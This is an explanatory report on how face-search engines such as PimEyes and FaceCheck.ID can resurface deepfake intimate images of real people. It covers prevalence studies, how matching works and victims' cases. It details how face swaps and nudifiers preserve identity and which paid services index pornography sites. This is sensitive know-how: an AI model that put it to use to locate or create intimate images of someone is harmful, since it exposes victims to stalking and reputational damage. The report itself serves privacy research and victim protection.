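# Face-search engines and the long-term harm of synthetic intimate images

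## What synthetic intimate images are and how a face-search engine works

A synthetic intimate image is a sexual or nude picture or video of a real person that someone has made or altered with software, without that person's consent. Most people know it as deepfake pornography. Researchers also call it AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery or synthetic intimate image abuse, the term used by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group in London. A face-search engine is a service that takes a photo of a face and returns other pictures of that face from the web, with links. Because a synthetic intimate image shows its target's face, it can come up years later when someone uploads an ordinary portrait of the person, even if nobody ever labelled the fake with a name.

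Makers of these images use software in three ways. In a face swap, the program takes the target's face from ordinary photos and fits it onto a performer in an existing pornographic picture or video, adjusting it to the angle and light. A "nudifier" starts with a real photo of the target clothed and replaces the clothes with an invented nude body, leaving the face and much of the background roughly unchanged. An image generator creates the whole picture, including the body and the room, using one or more photos of the target to reproduce the face. Early face-swap programs needed hundreds of pictures of the target, but the tools that Puglielli and Craanen (2025) examined for ISD in *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* can work from a single photo.

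### How many people, and whom

Nobody can count the images directly, since many never leave the maker's phone or computer. Recent figures are instead counts of victims, named politicians or website visits, and at first they seem inconsistent about who is targeted.

Researchers led by RMIT University in Melbourne surveyed more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. According to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026), 7 percent reported that, since they turned 18, someone had made an intimate image of them with AI, shared one, or threatened to. Men reported this more often than women (10.2 percent versus 3.8 percent), but women reported worse effects, including fear for their safety.

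Audits of what is on the web, by contrast, find far more women than men in sexual deepfakes. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) checked 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union and found 138 women and nine men "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes, or one in fourteen women and one in five hundred men. After adjustment for age, prominence, political lean and other factors, the risk for women was 33 times that for men.

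"Associated with" is a broad phrase, as a follow-up study of the European Parliament shows. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members and counted 50 as associated, 46 of them women, or about one in six of the women members. But they found live manipulated pictures of only eight members, all women, or about one in 35 of the women. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudifier. Many of the remaining hits were search-index entries for content that was gone or perhaps had never existed. One in six therefore overstates how many of the women have a fake online. The search may also have missed some, because a search by name cannot find a picture that carries no name.

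The survey and the audits can both be right. The survey counts threats and unpublished images, so it includes a man blackmailed with a faked nude even if the picture never reached a website. It also misses people who don't know that a fake of them exists. The audits are a better guide to what a face search can find, because an engine can only index images on the open web, where the people targeted by fakes are overwhelmingly women.

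Puglielli and Craanen found 31 websites offering tools for making synthetic intimate images, with almost 21 million visits between them in May 2025. The smallest had 375 visits and the largest nearly four million. Not every visit necessarily produces an image, so these figures measure demand but are a poor guide to output. Shultz writes that since several large public collections closed, production has moved out of sight, often to programs that people run on their own computers.

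Sexual images of under-18s are legally child sexual abuse material, and in Britain and the United States this includes fakes that show a real child. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British charity that tracks such material, identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98 percent of those where analysts recorded age and gender. The rise partly reflects how much the charity searched, since the figures count only the images it found. Hundreds of British under-18s who reported nude or sexual imagery of themselves also said that someone had faked or manipulated it, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse*.

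### How a face-search engine works

A face-search engine does most of its processing before anyone searches. A crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, downloads pages and their pictures, much as a general search engine does. A face detector then finds and crops each face in the pictures.

Next, a neural network turns each cut-out face into a face template, a list of numbers (commonly 512 of them). Engineers train the network on many photos of many people, adjusting it until two photos of one person give similar lists and photos of different people give dissimilar ones. No single number represents a measurement such as nose length. *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* (Köver, 2026) describes the best-known engine, PimEyes, in the familiar terms of distances between eyes, nose and mouth, which is a simplification.

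Finally, the engine stores the template with the address of the page. *Protego* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on altering photos so that such engines cannot match them, assumes that each entry holds the face picture and a snapshot of the page it came from. None of these steps requires the person's identity.

When a user uploads a photo, the engine computes a template for that face with the same network and compares it with every template in the index. Wang and colleagues write this as a formula. With slightly simpler notation:

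$$\mathrm{SEARCH}(q) = \mathrm{Top}_K\big[\,\mathrm{SIM}(F(q), F(x)) \;:\; x \in D\,\big]$$

Here *q* is the uploaded face, *D* the index, *x* any face in it, and *F* the network that turns a face into a template. SIM is the similarity score, the cosine of the angle between two templates:

$$\mathrm{SIM}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

The similarity score is 1 when two templates point in exactly the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. Top-K keeps the *K* stored faces with the highest scores, and the engine shows them with their links.

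For example, suppose each template has only two numbers and the uploaded face has the template (0.6, 0.8). The index holds three faces, with templates (0.8, 0.6), (1, 0) and (0.8, −0.6). Their scores are 0.96, 0.6 and 0, so with *K* = 2 the engine returns the first two.

The second of those may well be a stranger, because the formula ranks faces and returns *K* of them whether or not the person is in the index. To avoid that, an engine needs a threshold score below which it shows nothing, or at least a label that tells the user how far to trust each result.

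The company behind PimEyes rejects most of this as a description of its own product. Its director, Giorgi Gobronidze, told the trade news site Biometric Update (*Pimeyes’ new tool will be able to search billions of faces*, 2025) that the engine extracts no biometric identifiers and instead compares "photographic indexes" built from features such as shapes, colour profile, contrast and focal length. That is hard to reconcile with what the engine does, because two photos of one woman, taken years apart in different rooms with different cameras, show the same face but have very little in common in colour, contrast or focal length. PimEyes' own home page, *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, advertises "industry-leading facial recognition accuracy". The wording matters legally because European data protection law treats biometric data more strictly than ordinary pictures.

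### Searching by name, by picture and by face

Suppose that six years ago someone used an image generator to make a fake intimate image of a woman and posted it on an obscure forum. The post does not mention her name, and the file name is a string of digits. A stranger now has her name and the portrait from her employer's website.

A search for her name on a general search engine will not return the forum page, because her name is not on it.

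A reverse image search with the portrait will not return the fake either, because this kind of search looks for copies of one picture. TinEye, a long-running service, crawls the web, computes a compact fingerprint of each whole image and compares fingerprints. It can find cropped, resized or heavily edited copies, but TinEye says it cannot find different images of the same person. The fake is not a copy of the portrait, so it does not match. Google says its Lens tool compares the objects in a picture with other images and ranks those images by similarity and relevance. Searching with a portrait this way will tend to bring back pictures that look similar overall.

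A face search with the same portrait can return the forum page if the crawler has visited it and the face in the fake is close enough to hers. The search compares only the faces.

A reverse image search might find a nudified photo if the stranger had the same photo that the maker altered, because the background and pose would still be there. It would fail with any other photo of her, but a face search does not need the original photo.

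### The public services in 2026

PimEyes now claims an index of more than 10 billion images, 50 million updates a day and over 500,000 users. In October 2023, the New York Times, citing Gobronidze, reported nearly three billion faces and about 118,000 searches a day, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Face Search Engine PimEyes Blocks Searches of Children's Faces*. In July 2025, Gobronidze spoke of 3.5 billion indexes. These figures count different things (images, faces and "indexes"), so they do not show that the index has tripled. All of them come from the company.

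The kinds of sites a face-search engine indexes matter more here than the size of its index. In 2022, a reporter ran a dozen journalists' faces through PimEyes for a story the Star Tribune published as *A face search engine anyone can use is alarmingly accurate*. The results came from news articles, wedding photographers' pages, review sites, blogs and pornography sites.

Michigan Public (2023) reported that anyone can use a basic version of PimEyes for free. Köver writes that the cheapest subscription, which allows 75 searches a day, cost €32.90 a month in Germany in October 2026. The most expensive plan has no daily limit and includes 500 alerts, which notify the customer when a new picture of a face appears. In July 2025, the company announced that it would add a search of online videos within three months.

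Users must confirm that they are of legal age and have a legal right to make the search. Gobronidze also mentioned a "self-search only" rule in comments to the trade site Biometric Update for its article *Pimeyes responds to US senator's claims of enabling ICE doxing*. The rule is hard to take literally, since few people need 75 searches a day for their own face, and the home page offers the service to lawyers, private investigators and security teams. One user told a reporter in 2022 that he looked for explicit photos of his Facebook friends.

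The company enforces its terms to some degree. Between January and the start of November 2025, it blocked 6,998 accounts and intercepted 7,414 searches. If people were still searching at the 2023 rate, it intercepted about one search in 5,000.

PimEyes has also banned searches of minors since 2023. The ban applies to the face a user uploads, so an adult's current photo could presumably still match a picture from when that person was sixteen, unless the company also filters its stored pictures.

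PimEyes is relatively open about its ownership for a face-search engine. It belongs to EMEARobotics, a company in Dubai, and Gobronidze runs it from Georgia. It had a team of 12 in 2025. Good face recognition networks are free to download, as Wang and colleagues note, which helps explain how so few people can run the service. It was still open to users in Germany in October 2026, although the EU has banned building face databases by untargeted scraping since February 2025.

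FaceCheck.ID covers more than PimEyes because it includes social media. It also collects mugshots, sex-offender registers, news, blogs and videos. It labels similarity scores of 90 to 100 a "certain match", 83 to 89 "confident", 70 to 82 "uncertain" and 50 to 69 "weak". On its home page, *Reverse Image Search*, the company forbids customers to use the results for decisions about employment, credit, insurance or tenants, and says it has trained its software not to index children's faces.

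The size of FaceCheck ID's index is unclear. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition search engine claims 50K new photos of missing people* cites the site's figure of 920,000 "faces" in December 2024, which looks too low for a service that advertises millions of faces from criminal records alone. The firm operated from Honolulu, was registered in Belize and took payment only in cryptocurrency. It did not reply when Biometric Update asked how it had acquired its photos. It sold developers direct access for use in their own programs and, unlike PimEyes, did not restrict bulk searching. ToolJunction's *About FaceCheck ID*, a third-party listing, gives prices from $6 for 12 searches (50 cents each) to $597 for 3,333 (about 18 cents each).

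Lenso.ai is a Polish service that Biometric Update's *lenso.ai* entry describes as a reverse image search with face search among its features. It offers face matching only in some regions. According to its *FAQ*, searching is free and most results are open, but users must subscribe to see the source of every result. The plans on its *Pricing* page unlock 50, 500 or 5,000 results a month, and the largest also lets developers build the search into their own websites. Dautovic (2025), in a review that earns commission from sales, gave a starting price of $15.99 a month.

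New services keep appearing. FaceSearch's *Find where your face appears online* offers two free searches and then charges from $5 a week. The only publisher it names is Humanity Founders. FaceSearch advertises the same six kinds of source as FaceCheck.ID, including mugshots and scammers, so it may be imitating that service or reselling another company's index.

The ownership of face-search services is often unclear. Silverman (2025), in *How 9 facial recognition services handle images, disclose ownership, and more*, sent a questionnaire to nine services. Three answered it, a fourth replied by email, and some would not say who owned them. One operated from Iran. Anyone who uploads a face to such a service may therefore be trusting an operator they cannot trace. PimEyes says it never stores uploads without permission, but a careless operator can still expose people's pictures. Arntz (2026),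 in *9 million images of people’s faces exposed by reverse lookup service*, describes an open database of face pictures that belonged to ClarityCheck, a people-finding service.

Clearview AI is the most famous face-search company, and Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* puts its index at 60 billion faces. Clearview sells mainly to police, so an employer or an ex-partner would ordinarily have to use one of the smaller public services.

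## Being findable: what changes when a person can be searched by face

Findability is how easily someone who does not know that a picture exists can find it, starting from the person it shows. A face-search engine changes findability without putting new pictures online or opening locked pages, and for a synthetic intimate image that change can be the important one.

A picture can be online without being public, if a password guards the page. It can also be public with almost no findability, as when it sits in an old forum thread that anyone may open but nobody can reach by starting from the woman in the picture. A picture with high findability may never be seen because nobody looks for it, and people sometimes stumble on one that was hard to find. For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025) interviewed an Australian woman, whom they call Poppy, who learned of a fake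 of herself when a stranger she never identified emailed her a link.

### Practical obscurity

Practical obscurity is the legal term for the protection people have when information about them is public but hard to find or to connect to them. It entered American law through the Supreme Court's decision in *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A CBS correspondent and a press-freedom group had asked the FBI for Charles Medico's "rap sheet", a compiled list of any arrests, charges and convictions. A state commission had described his family's company as dominated by organised crime. The journalists argued that Medico had almost no privacy left to lose, because arrests and convictions are public events that courts record.

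The Court disagreed and let the FBI withhold the sheet. It saw a "vast difference" between records that a diligent searcher might find in courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. The individual facts may all have been public, but what mattered was the effort needed to gather them.

The justices added that, under the common law, the passage of time could make a once-public fact private again. They also cited an earlier case about disciplinary summaries, usually without names, that the Air Force Academy had posted on 40 squadron notice boards. The Court had recognised a privacy risk in that case because someone might still identify a former cadet from the details years later. However, the ruling interprets only one exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, which governs what federal agencies must release, and the justices noted that whether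 a person can sue for invasion of privacy is a separate question.

American courts have been less generous about the web. The law scholar Woodrow Hartzog and the information scientist Frederic Stutzman collected rulings that treat anything a stranger could open as public. In one, from 2002, a federal court in Puerto Rico held that a defendant had no reasonable expectation of privacy in a photo from a website that he called private and that was still under construction. Hartzog and Stutzman (2013), in *The Case for Online Obscurity*, proposed a sliding scale instead. On their definition, information online is obscure if it lacks one or more of four things:

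- search visibility: a search can reach it
- unprotected access: no password or privacy setting stands in the way
- identification: something ties it to a particular person
- clarity: an outsider can make sense of it

A nameless fake on an open forum has unprotected access, but it is still fairly obscure because a search for the woman it depicts won't find it and nothing on the page identifies her. Face search removes both protections, because her face is both the search term and the link to her. Hartzog and Stutzman had in mind an "irrefutable" link, though, and a similarity score is never that. Their idea of clarity also fits fakes poorly. They were thinking of in-jokes and half-heard gossip that outsiders cannot follow, whereas a viewer understands a sexual picture immediately, even though what a fake shows is false.

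They had foreseen part of the problem. One question they thought the law could not answer was whether a website that adds searchable face recognition breaks a promise to people who uploaded their photos before anyone could search them.

Hartzog and Stutzman quote another legal scholar, Heidi Reamer Anderson, who considered the loss minor compared with the benefits of openness. Her argument has some force when what comes to light is true, such as a conviction for fraud, but very little when it is fabricated.

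According to a 2013 essay on the site of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), obscurity doesn't stop determined searchers with the right tools, but the effort it requires deters less committed ones. A recruiter with forty applications to read, for example, has little commitment to any one search, and probably wouldn't look into an applicant if it took an afternoon of detective work but would if it took one photo upload.

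### The amplification argument

The claim that face search adds to the harm of an old fake, the amplification argument, needs five premises to hold together.

1. The image stays online. This is false if the host deletes it, the site closes or the maker never posts it. Closing one site does not seem to shrink the trade as a whole. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) followed three websites after a well-known fourth one shut down and after the US Take It Down Act, a law against publishing intimate images without consent. Activity on all three stayed at or above the level that the researchers' model predicted without those events. That is evidence about supply, however, and any single old picture may still vanish with its host.

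2. A face-search engine indexes it. Engines cannot crawl private chats, which is where many fakes go. The perpetrators whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed mostly sent theirs by direct message or to chat groups on services such as WhatsApp. One man said that he had been tempted to use pornography sites to damage his former partner's career, but kept to WhatsApp groups, some with up to 50 members. Other fakes do reach the open web: one victim's appeared on free pornography sites as well as in messaging apps. PimEyes indexes pornography sites deliberately. It told the reporter behind CNN Business' *Anyone can use this powerful facial-recognition tool* that this lets people find "revenge porn" of themselves.

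3. The engine matches the face in the fake to the real person's face. This fails if the software has changed the face too much, or if so many lookalikes outrank the fake that it never makes the list.

4. Someone with power over that person, such as an employer or an admissions officer, runs a face search. This is false if such people look applicants up only by name, or not at all. PimEyes' own rules are unlikely to stop them, because the company admits that it cannot verify who is searching for a given face.

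5. The result sways that person. It will not if they spot the fake, doubt that it shows the applicant, or think that a sexual picture has nothing to do with the job.

All five premises have to hold at once, so in any given case the harm is no more likely than the least likely premise. The argument therefore looks weak for a single job application. It looks stronger over a working life, because the first three premises concern the picture and carry over from one application to the next, while the last two have another chance to hold each time.

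Write *a*, *b* and *c* for the chances that the image is still online, that an engine has indexed it and that the face matches. Let *s* be the chance that any one employer runs a face search, and *w* the chance that the result then costs the applicant the job. (Each is the chance given that the earlier steps have held.) If *n* employers act independently and nothing about the picture changes, the chance of losing at least one job is

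$$P = abc\,\big[\,1-(1-sw)^n\,\big]$$

With made-up values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 for the picture, 0.05 for *s* and 0.5 for *w*, one application has a 0.5 percent chance of going wrong. Over twenty applications, the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 8 percent, and it can never pass 20 percent, the chance that the picture is there to find. Nobody has measured these quantities together, so the formula can only illustrate the general pattern of the risk. It does show why getting the picture deleted matters so much, since deletion protects the person against every later search, whoever makes it.

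### One applicant, three searches

In an invented case, Ines is 19 when a fellow student runs a holiday photo of her through a nudifier and posts the result on an open forum, with a joke caption that doesn't name her. She never hears about it. At 26 she applies for a job at an accountancy firm. The recruiter has her name and the portrait on her CV, and is curious about her.

| Search | What the recruiter enters | What comes back |
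|---|---|---|
| Name search | Her full name | Her professional profile, an article she wrote for the student newspaper, results from a running club |
| Reverse image search | The CV portrait | Her last employer's staff page, which uses the same portrait, and some pictures that look broadly similar |
| Face search | The CV portrait | The staff page, a photo from the student newspaper, the fake with a link to the forum, and several women who resemble her |

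The forum page still does not name her, but the recruiter already has her name from her CV. The age of the image is not much of an obstacle either. A 2021 *Washington Post* report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes a German man who uploaded a 17-year-old photo of himself drinking a beer on a train. PimEyes matched it to a recent YouTube video of him.

The recruiter may learn very little from the result and still be influenced by it. In 2021, PimEyes showed non-paying users small, slightly pixelated results and charged them to open the pages the images came from. A recruiter who did not pay would have seen what looked like a naked Ines, with no caption, date or website to help in judging the image. The CNN Business reporter's searches also brought up plenty of pornographic pictures of women who resembled her, so a search could give a bad impression of an applicant even if no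 fake of her exists.

The reverse image search might also have found the fake if Ines had put the original holiday photo on her CV. The name search might have been enough if someone had added her name in a reply under the picture. None of the three searches would have shown the fake if the student had posted it in a private chat.

Face search can also lead from the fake to the person, which is closer to stalking than to screening by an employer. A visitor to the forum who likes the fake can upload it, find the staff page and learn who Ines is and where she works. PimEyes doesn't give names, but in the CNN Business test it often took only a click or two to get from a face to a name. The reporter tried it on a consenting friend who had a fairly small online presence, and one of the first results was the friend's own website, which had his name in the address. The *Post* report describes PimEyes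 subscribers on anonymous forums who offered to search any photo for others, nearly always photos of girls and women.

### Cher Scarlett's photos

The best-documented case of a face search bringing back old sexual pictures involves real photos, not fakes. *She thought a dark moment in her past was forgotten*, by the CNN reporter Metz, describes how Cher Scarlett, a software engineer in Washington State, tried PimEyes on 1 February 2022 after Metz had sent her an article about it. Scarlett wanted to know whether it would confuse her with her mother or her daughter. Under recent photos of herself, and among false matches showing Britney Spears and her sister, she saw explicit pictures of herself from 2005, when she was 19 and, by her account, was coerced in New York into humiliating and sometimes violent sexual acts on camera.

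At first she thought someone had "photoshopped" her face onto pornography. Then she recognised her shirt and her hair. She uploaded an innocuous old picture of herself in a turquoise top, and it led her to dozens more explicit images on various sites.

Scarlett had also changed her name. She began using her present surname in 2018 and made it official in December 2021. CPO Magazine's *PimEyes Face Search Engine Alarmingly Thorough and Accurate* reports that the pictures came from a shoot under a different name, and that she had not believed any website still showed them. One upload ended the considerable practical obscurity that her new name and the passing of 17 years had given her.

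Her case shows that the first three premises can hold for real photos over a long period. It is not evidence for the other two, because she ran the search herself and started a new job the following month. The results also depended on which photo was used. In May 2022, Metz searched with Scarlett's permission, using a new portrait and a $30 subscription. PimEyes reported 73 results but displayed two, both harmless. The 2005 picture in the turquoise top still brought up many explicit images. By then PimEyes had approved Scarlett's opt-out, which may have affected the results. But an employer with only her current portrait and the cheapest plan might have seen nothing explicit that day.

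Gobronidze, the director of PimEyes, told Metz that the problem was not the search engine but the photos and the people who had uploaded them. He is right that without the photos there would be nothing to find, but the Supreme Court concluded in 1989 that gathering scattered items in one searchable place does a harm of its own. The journalists in that case had reasoned much as Gobronidze did, arguing that the public events behind a rap sheet left little privacy to protect. US senator Marsha Blackburn cited Metz's article in a 2025 letter about PimEyes.

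In another example involving real photos, Rachel Thorn, a professor at Kyoto Seika University, told CNN Business that she had uploaded a selfie from an acquaintance who used to work in pornography, and that pornographic pictures of the acquaintance appeared. Thorn was searching for someone other than herself, though she already knew about the acquaintance's past work.

In the documented cases involving fakes, the images reached people in other ways. *There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian woman, whom researchers call Taylor, who discovered that someone had opened an account in her name on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content, with her face on another woman's naked body. One of her managers followed the page. When she told him it was fake, he said he had thought it was a "side hustle". *Perception of Deepfakes among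 Bangladeshi Women* (2026) describes a 23-year-old student, Riya, whose peers passed around sexual pictures with her face on them. Others pressured her to resign from every student organisation she belonged to, and her mother told her to leave university.

These two cases support the last premise, that people with some power over the victim take fakes seriously or act on them. Neither involved a face search. The pictures reached people who already knew the victim, through an account in her name in one case and through student networks in the other. The evidence still lacks a confirmed case in which an employer found a fake by face and acted on it. Such cases would be hard to spot even if common, since rejected applicants seldom learn the reason and PimEyes does not reveal who searched for a face.

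### Living with a picture that might turn up

Surveys are better at counting victims than at tracking them over time. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports a survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries, run by the polling firm YouGov in mid-2023. Eight percent said that, since they turned 18, someone had digitally altered their face or body to show them nude or in a sexual way without their permission. The total rose to 22.6 percent when it included people whose images had been secretly taken, stolen or shared, or who had been threatened with sharing.

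Of all these victims, 61.4 percent reported at least one harm, most often to their mental health (33.4 percent). Women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report mental health harm. Nearly a third of victims had told nobody. The questions about harm covered each victim's most significant experience, whatever its type, so the results cannot isolate the effect of fakes.

It also found that about three-quarters of the 274 written answers under "other" described no impact, and some respondents said this was because the picture had never got out. Others suffered from the mere possibility of exposure, like a Polish woman who was "terrified that the material would be made public to a wider group".

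In June 2024, Flynn and colleagues interviewed 15 Australian victims of sexual fakes, including Poppy and Taylor, and some described that dread in more detail. A recruitment company found the 11 women and four men, who were aged 18 to 49, and a group this small cannot show how common any effect is. When Ashanti heard that an employer would run background checks, she wondered how she would "begin to explain that to a person in corporate life". She also imagined someone finding the image in 20 years' time and using it against her. Kim, who works with children in a small community, feared that somebody would report her as unsuitable.

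Several participants had pulled back from ordinary life online. Kim gave up social media and social WhatsApp groups. Stella now sends photos only to close friends and family, mostly one to one. Participants also dreaded having to prove that an image was fake, a burden that victims of real leaked photos do not face. Stella, for example, might have to show a police officer that the body was not hers.

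It is unclear how many victims never apply for a job at all. Ashanti described feeling afraid during a hiring process, not avoiding one. Among victims of real images, there is at least one clear case of lost work. In *All of Me Is Completely Different*, a study of people who suffered technology-assisted sexual abuse as children, a woman called Anna never returned to a job after a colleague recognised her from videos online. Others in the study described the pictures' existence as something like a ticking bomb.

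Repeated self-searching is also easier to document for real photos than for synthetic ones. Scarlett began with PimEyes' $30 monthly plan, moved to the $80 plan and in April 2022 to the $300 one, which turned up more explicit pictures. Adam Massey, a lawyer who represents victims of such abuse, told Metz that each new place where an image appears is "a new jolt". A search that finds nothing may not bring much relief, because the engine could index the picture a week later.

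Findability can do harm when nobody searches. Someone in Ines's position who does know about the fake cannot tell whether an employer has looked, even if she is rejected. If she thinks there is even a small chance of having to explain a naked picture to a future boss, she may decide that a job with a background check, or one working with children, is not worth the risk. She then loses the opportunity, though the employer might never have searched. The people in the Flynn interviews feared background checks, leaks and screenshots, and people had such fears before public face search existed. Face search gives these fears a firmer basis, but the interviews cannot show how much it adds.

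Deleting one's own photos, the most common defence, may even backfire. If Ines deleted hers, a visitor to the forum would find it harder to get from the fake to her name, but a recruiter who already has her portrait could still use it to find the fake. With fewer ordinary pictures of her in the engine's index, the fake would also make up a larger share of the results.

### When the fake already carries a name

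One objection is that face search adds little, because many fakes come with the victim's name attached and a general search engine already finds them. There is evidence for this. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* notes that intimate images often appear with identifying information, although part of the research it cites dates from 2017 and largely predates sexual deepfakes. Taylor's false account bore her name, and Ashanti also found an account in hers. The appeal of a fake of a politician or celebrity usually depends on the name, and Shultz and colleagues found the fakes of European politicians by searching for names.

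The objection is strongest for someone with a public profile and an unusual name. It is weaker for someone with a common name, whose fake may rank below thousands of results about other people, and for someone who has changed names, as Scarlett did. It also weakens once a general search engine has delisted the page for searches on the victim's name, because the page stays online, where a face-search crawler can still reach it. A picture can also lose the name attached to it as people copy it from site to site.

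More victims are now private people. The same 2026 study describes a shift towards targets whom the makers know from school or work. A classmate who posts a picture to amuse a group chat does not need to name the victim, since everyone in the chat knows the face. If one of them later reposts the picture on an open forum, it will have no name attached.

Surveys and audits by name cannot show how many fakes on the open web have no name attached. The effect of face search depends heavily on who the target is. An employer who uses it learns little new about a member of parliament whose fakes already turn up under her name. For Ines, face search is the only one of the three searches that leads to the forum.

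## Why a fabricated image matches the real person's face

The amplification argument depends on face-search engines matching the face in a fake to the real person's face. These engines compare face templates and do not check whether a picture is genuine. Software can hardly make a convincing fake of someone without reproducing much of what a template records. Face swaps reproduce it very reliably. Photos in which software has changed only the body should too, because the face is unaltered. Images generated from scratch range from close likenesses to faces that barely resemble the person.

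### How a face swap keeps the victim's identity

Most current face-swap programs contain their own face-recognition network. *FaceSwapGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on protecting photos from such programs, describes the usual design. The recognition network, which researchers call an identity encoder, turns the victim's face into a list of identity features, much like a face template. Another part of the program extracts the features to keep from the picture that receives the face, such as pose, expression and lighting. A generator then combines the two into a new face.

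Developers train the generator to hold on to the identity features. During training, the program passes each face it produces back through the encoder, and the training procedure adds a penalty, usually of this form:

$$L_{\mathrm{id}} = 1 - \mathrm{SIM}\big(E(\text{swapped face}),\, E(\text{victim's photo})\big)$$

*E* is the identity encoder, and SIM is the similarity score, as before. The penalty is zero when the two templates point in the same direction. Over many examples, training pushes the generator towards faces that a recognition network matches to the victim.

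A face-search engine usually compares faces with a different network from the one used in making the image. But all such networks learn the same task, so if one places a face near the victim's photos, another tends to as well.

Developers also judge face-swapping programs by how well recognition systems match the results to the real person. *DiffSwap++* (2025), which presents a newer swapping method, reports how often a recognition system finds the right person from a swapped face, as its first result or among its first five. It also treats a high rate of wrongly accepted swaps as a sign of quality. Swaps that are better by this standard are also easier for a face search to find.

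### What counts as a match

*How Private is Private?* (2026), a comparison of methods for disguising faces in photos, gives an idea of where the thresholds for a match lie. It scored three million pairs of photos of different people, using several recognition networks together. One pair in 100 scored above 0.172, one in 1,000 above 0.247 and one in 10,000 above 0.316. For single networks, the thresholds ran from 0.165 to 0.355.

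For a small example, suppose that templates have only three numbers. A woman's portrait has the template *p* = (2, 1, 2), a fake of her has *f* = (6, −3, 2) and a photo of a stranger has *s* = (2, 6, −3). The scores against her portrait are:

$$\mathrm{SIM}(p,f) = \frac{2\cdot 6 + 1\cdot(-3) + 2\cdot 2}{\sqrt{2^2+1^2+2^2}\,\sqrt{6^2+(-3)^2+2^2}} = \frac{13}{3\cdot 7} \approx 0.62$$

$$\mathrm{SIM}(p,s) = \frac{2\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 6 + 2\cdot(-3)}{3\cdot 7} = \frac{4}{21} \approx 0.19$$

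The fake passes all three thresholds. The stranger passes only the loosest one, which would produce a false match. Raising the threshold excludes strangers, but it also excludes fakes that resemble the victim only loosely.

### Match rates for face swaps

As a baseline for testing a protective change to victims' photos, Wang and colleagues first measured how often face swaps made from unprotected photos still match the victim. They used 100 celebrity portraits, each of a different person, as the victims' photos, and ten portraits of other people to receive the faces. Two programs, FaceShifter and SimSwap, each made all 1,000 combinations. Three academic recognition networks and three commercial face-verification services then compared every swapped face with the victim's portrait. An appendix repeats the comparison with FSGAN, an older program that has no identity encoder. The table gives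 the share of swapped faces that each system accepted as the victim.

| Recognition system | FaceShifter | SimSwap | FSGAN (no identity encoder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (academic) | 96.2% | 93.9% | 73.9% |
| FaceNet (academic) | 99.7% | 99.2% | 75.9% |
| CosFace (academic) | 87.2% | 81.3% | 66.1% |
| Baidu (commercial) | 91.6% | 94.4% | 49.9% |
| Tencent (commercial) | 95.4% | 97.9% | 66.0% |
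| Face++ (commercial) | 99.3% | 99.9% | 86.4% |

The last column supports the explanation above, since the program that does not extract identity features loses the victim's identity much more often. Even so, half or more of its swaps matched. The matches do not seem to depend on the swapper and the recogniser sharing a network. Wang and colleagues think ArcFace has the same underlying architecture as the encoders inside the two newer programs, yet FaceNet and Face++ matched more of the swaps than ArcFace did. Each system has its own threshold, so the table cannot show which recognises faces best.

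A badly made fake is not much safer for the victim. In another experiment, the same researchers deliberately spoiled the output of two programs that alter expressions and other facial features. The commercial services still matched more than 93 percent of the visibly distorted faces to the original person, and a few received higher match scores than the clean versions.

One feature of the test probably inflates these rates. The researchers compared each swap with the portrait used to make it, whereas a recruiter would upload a different photo of the same woman. Suppose the fake scores 0.8 against the photo its maker used, and that photo scores 0.8 against the portrait on her employer's website. If the two sets of differences are unrelated, the fake will score about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 against the portrait. In the worst case, the two angles of about 37 degrees each add up, and the score falls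 to 0.28, below the strictest of the three thresholds above.

In *DeepFakes* (2018), Korshunov and Marcel swapped faces within 16 pairs of people, using recordings of them speaking to a camera. They compared each fake with a reference built from two genuine videos of the person whose face it carried. Two recognition systems, VGG and FaceNet, made almost no mistakes on real recordings. At the same threshold, VGG accepted 85.6 percent of the better-quality fakes as that person, and FaceNet accepted 95 percent. The researchers had chosen pairs who already looked alike, which made a match easier than it would be in a real swap.

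*ID-Eraser* (2026), another paper on protecting photos, used the Baidu and Tencent services to compare swapped faces with the victims' photos. Without protection, the services confidently accepted the swaps as matches. The paper presents its protection as a way to prevent this.

### Photos with an altered body

Nudifiers and similar tools usually work by inpainting, which blanks out part of a photo and fills the gap with something new. If the gap covers the clothes but not the face, the fake contains the victim's real face. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on how laws against such images apply to AI, notes that the result may therefore carry a real person's likeness "by construction".

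Two of the experiments here are similar enough to nudification to be useful, though none measured nudified photos. *PRIVATEEDIT* (Tamboli, Punyamoorty and colleagues, 2026) describes a program meant to let people edit portraits with an online AI service without sending it their faces. The program hides the face, has the service turn the rest into a studio headshot, and then puts the original face back. In a test on 100 front-facing celebrity photos, the finished headshots scored 0.77 on average against the originals. The face had to fit a newly drawn head, so the program stretched it slightly and blended its edges and colours. A nudifier that leaves the head alone changes the face less than that, so its output should score at least as high.

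In the other experiment, Wang and colleagues used a generative program to change one feature of a face at a time, adding a fringe, a smile, glasses, a moustache or paler skin. More than 95 percent of the unprotected faces still matched. Software often makes small changes like these when it retouches a face to suit a new body.

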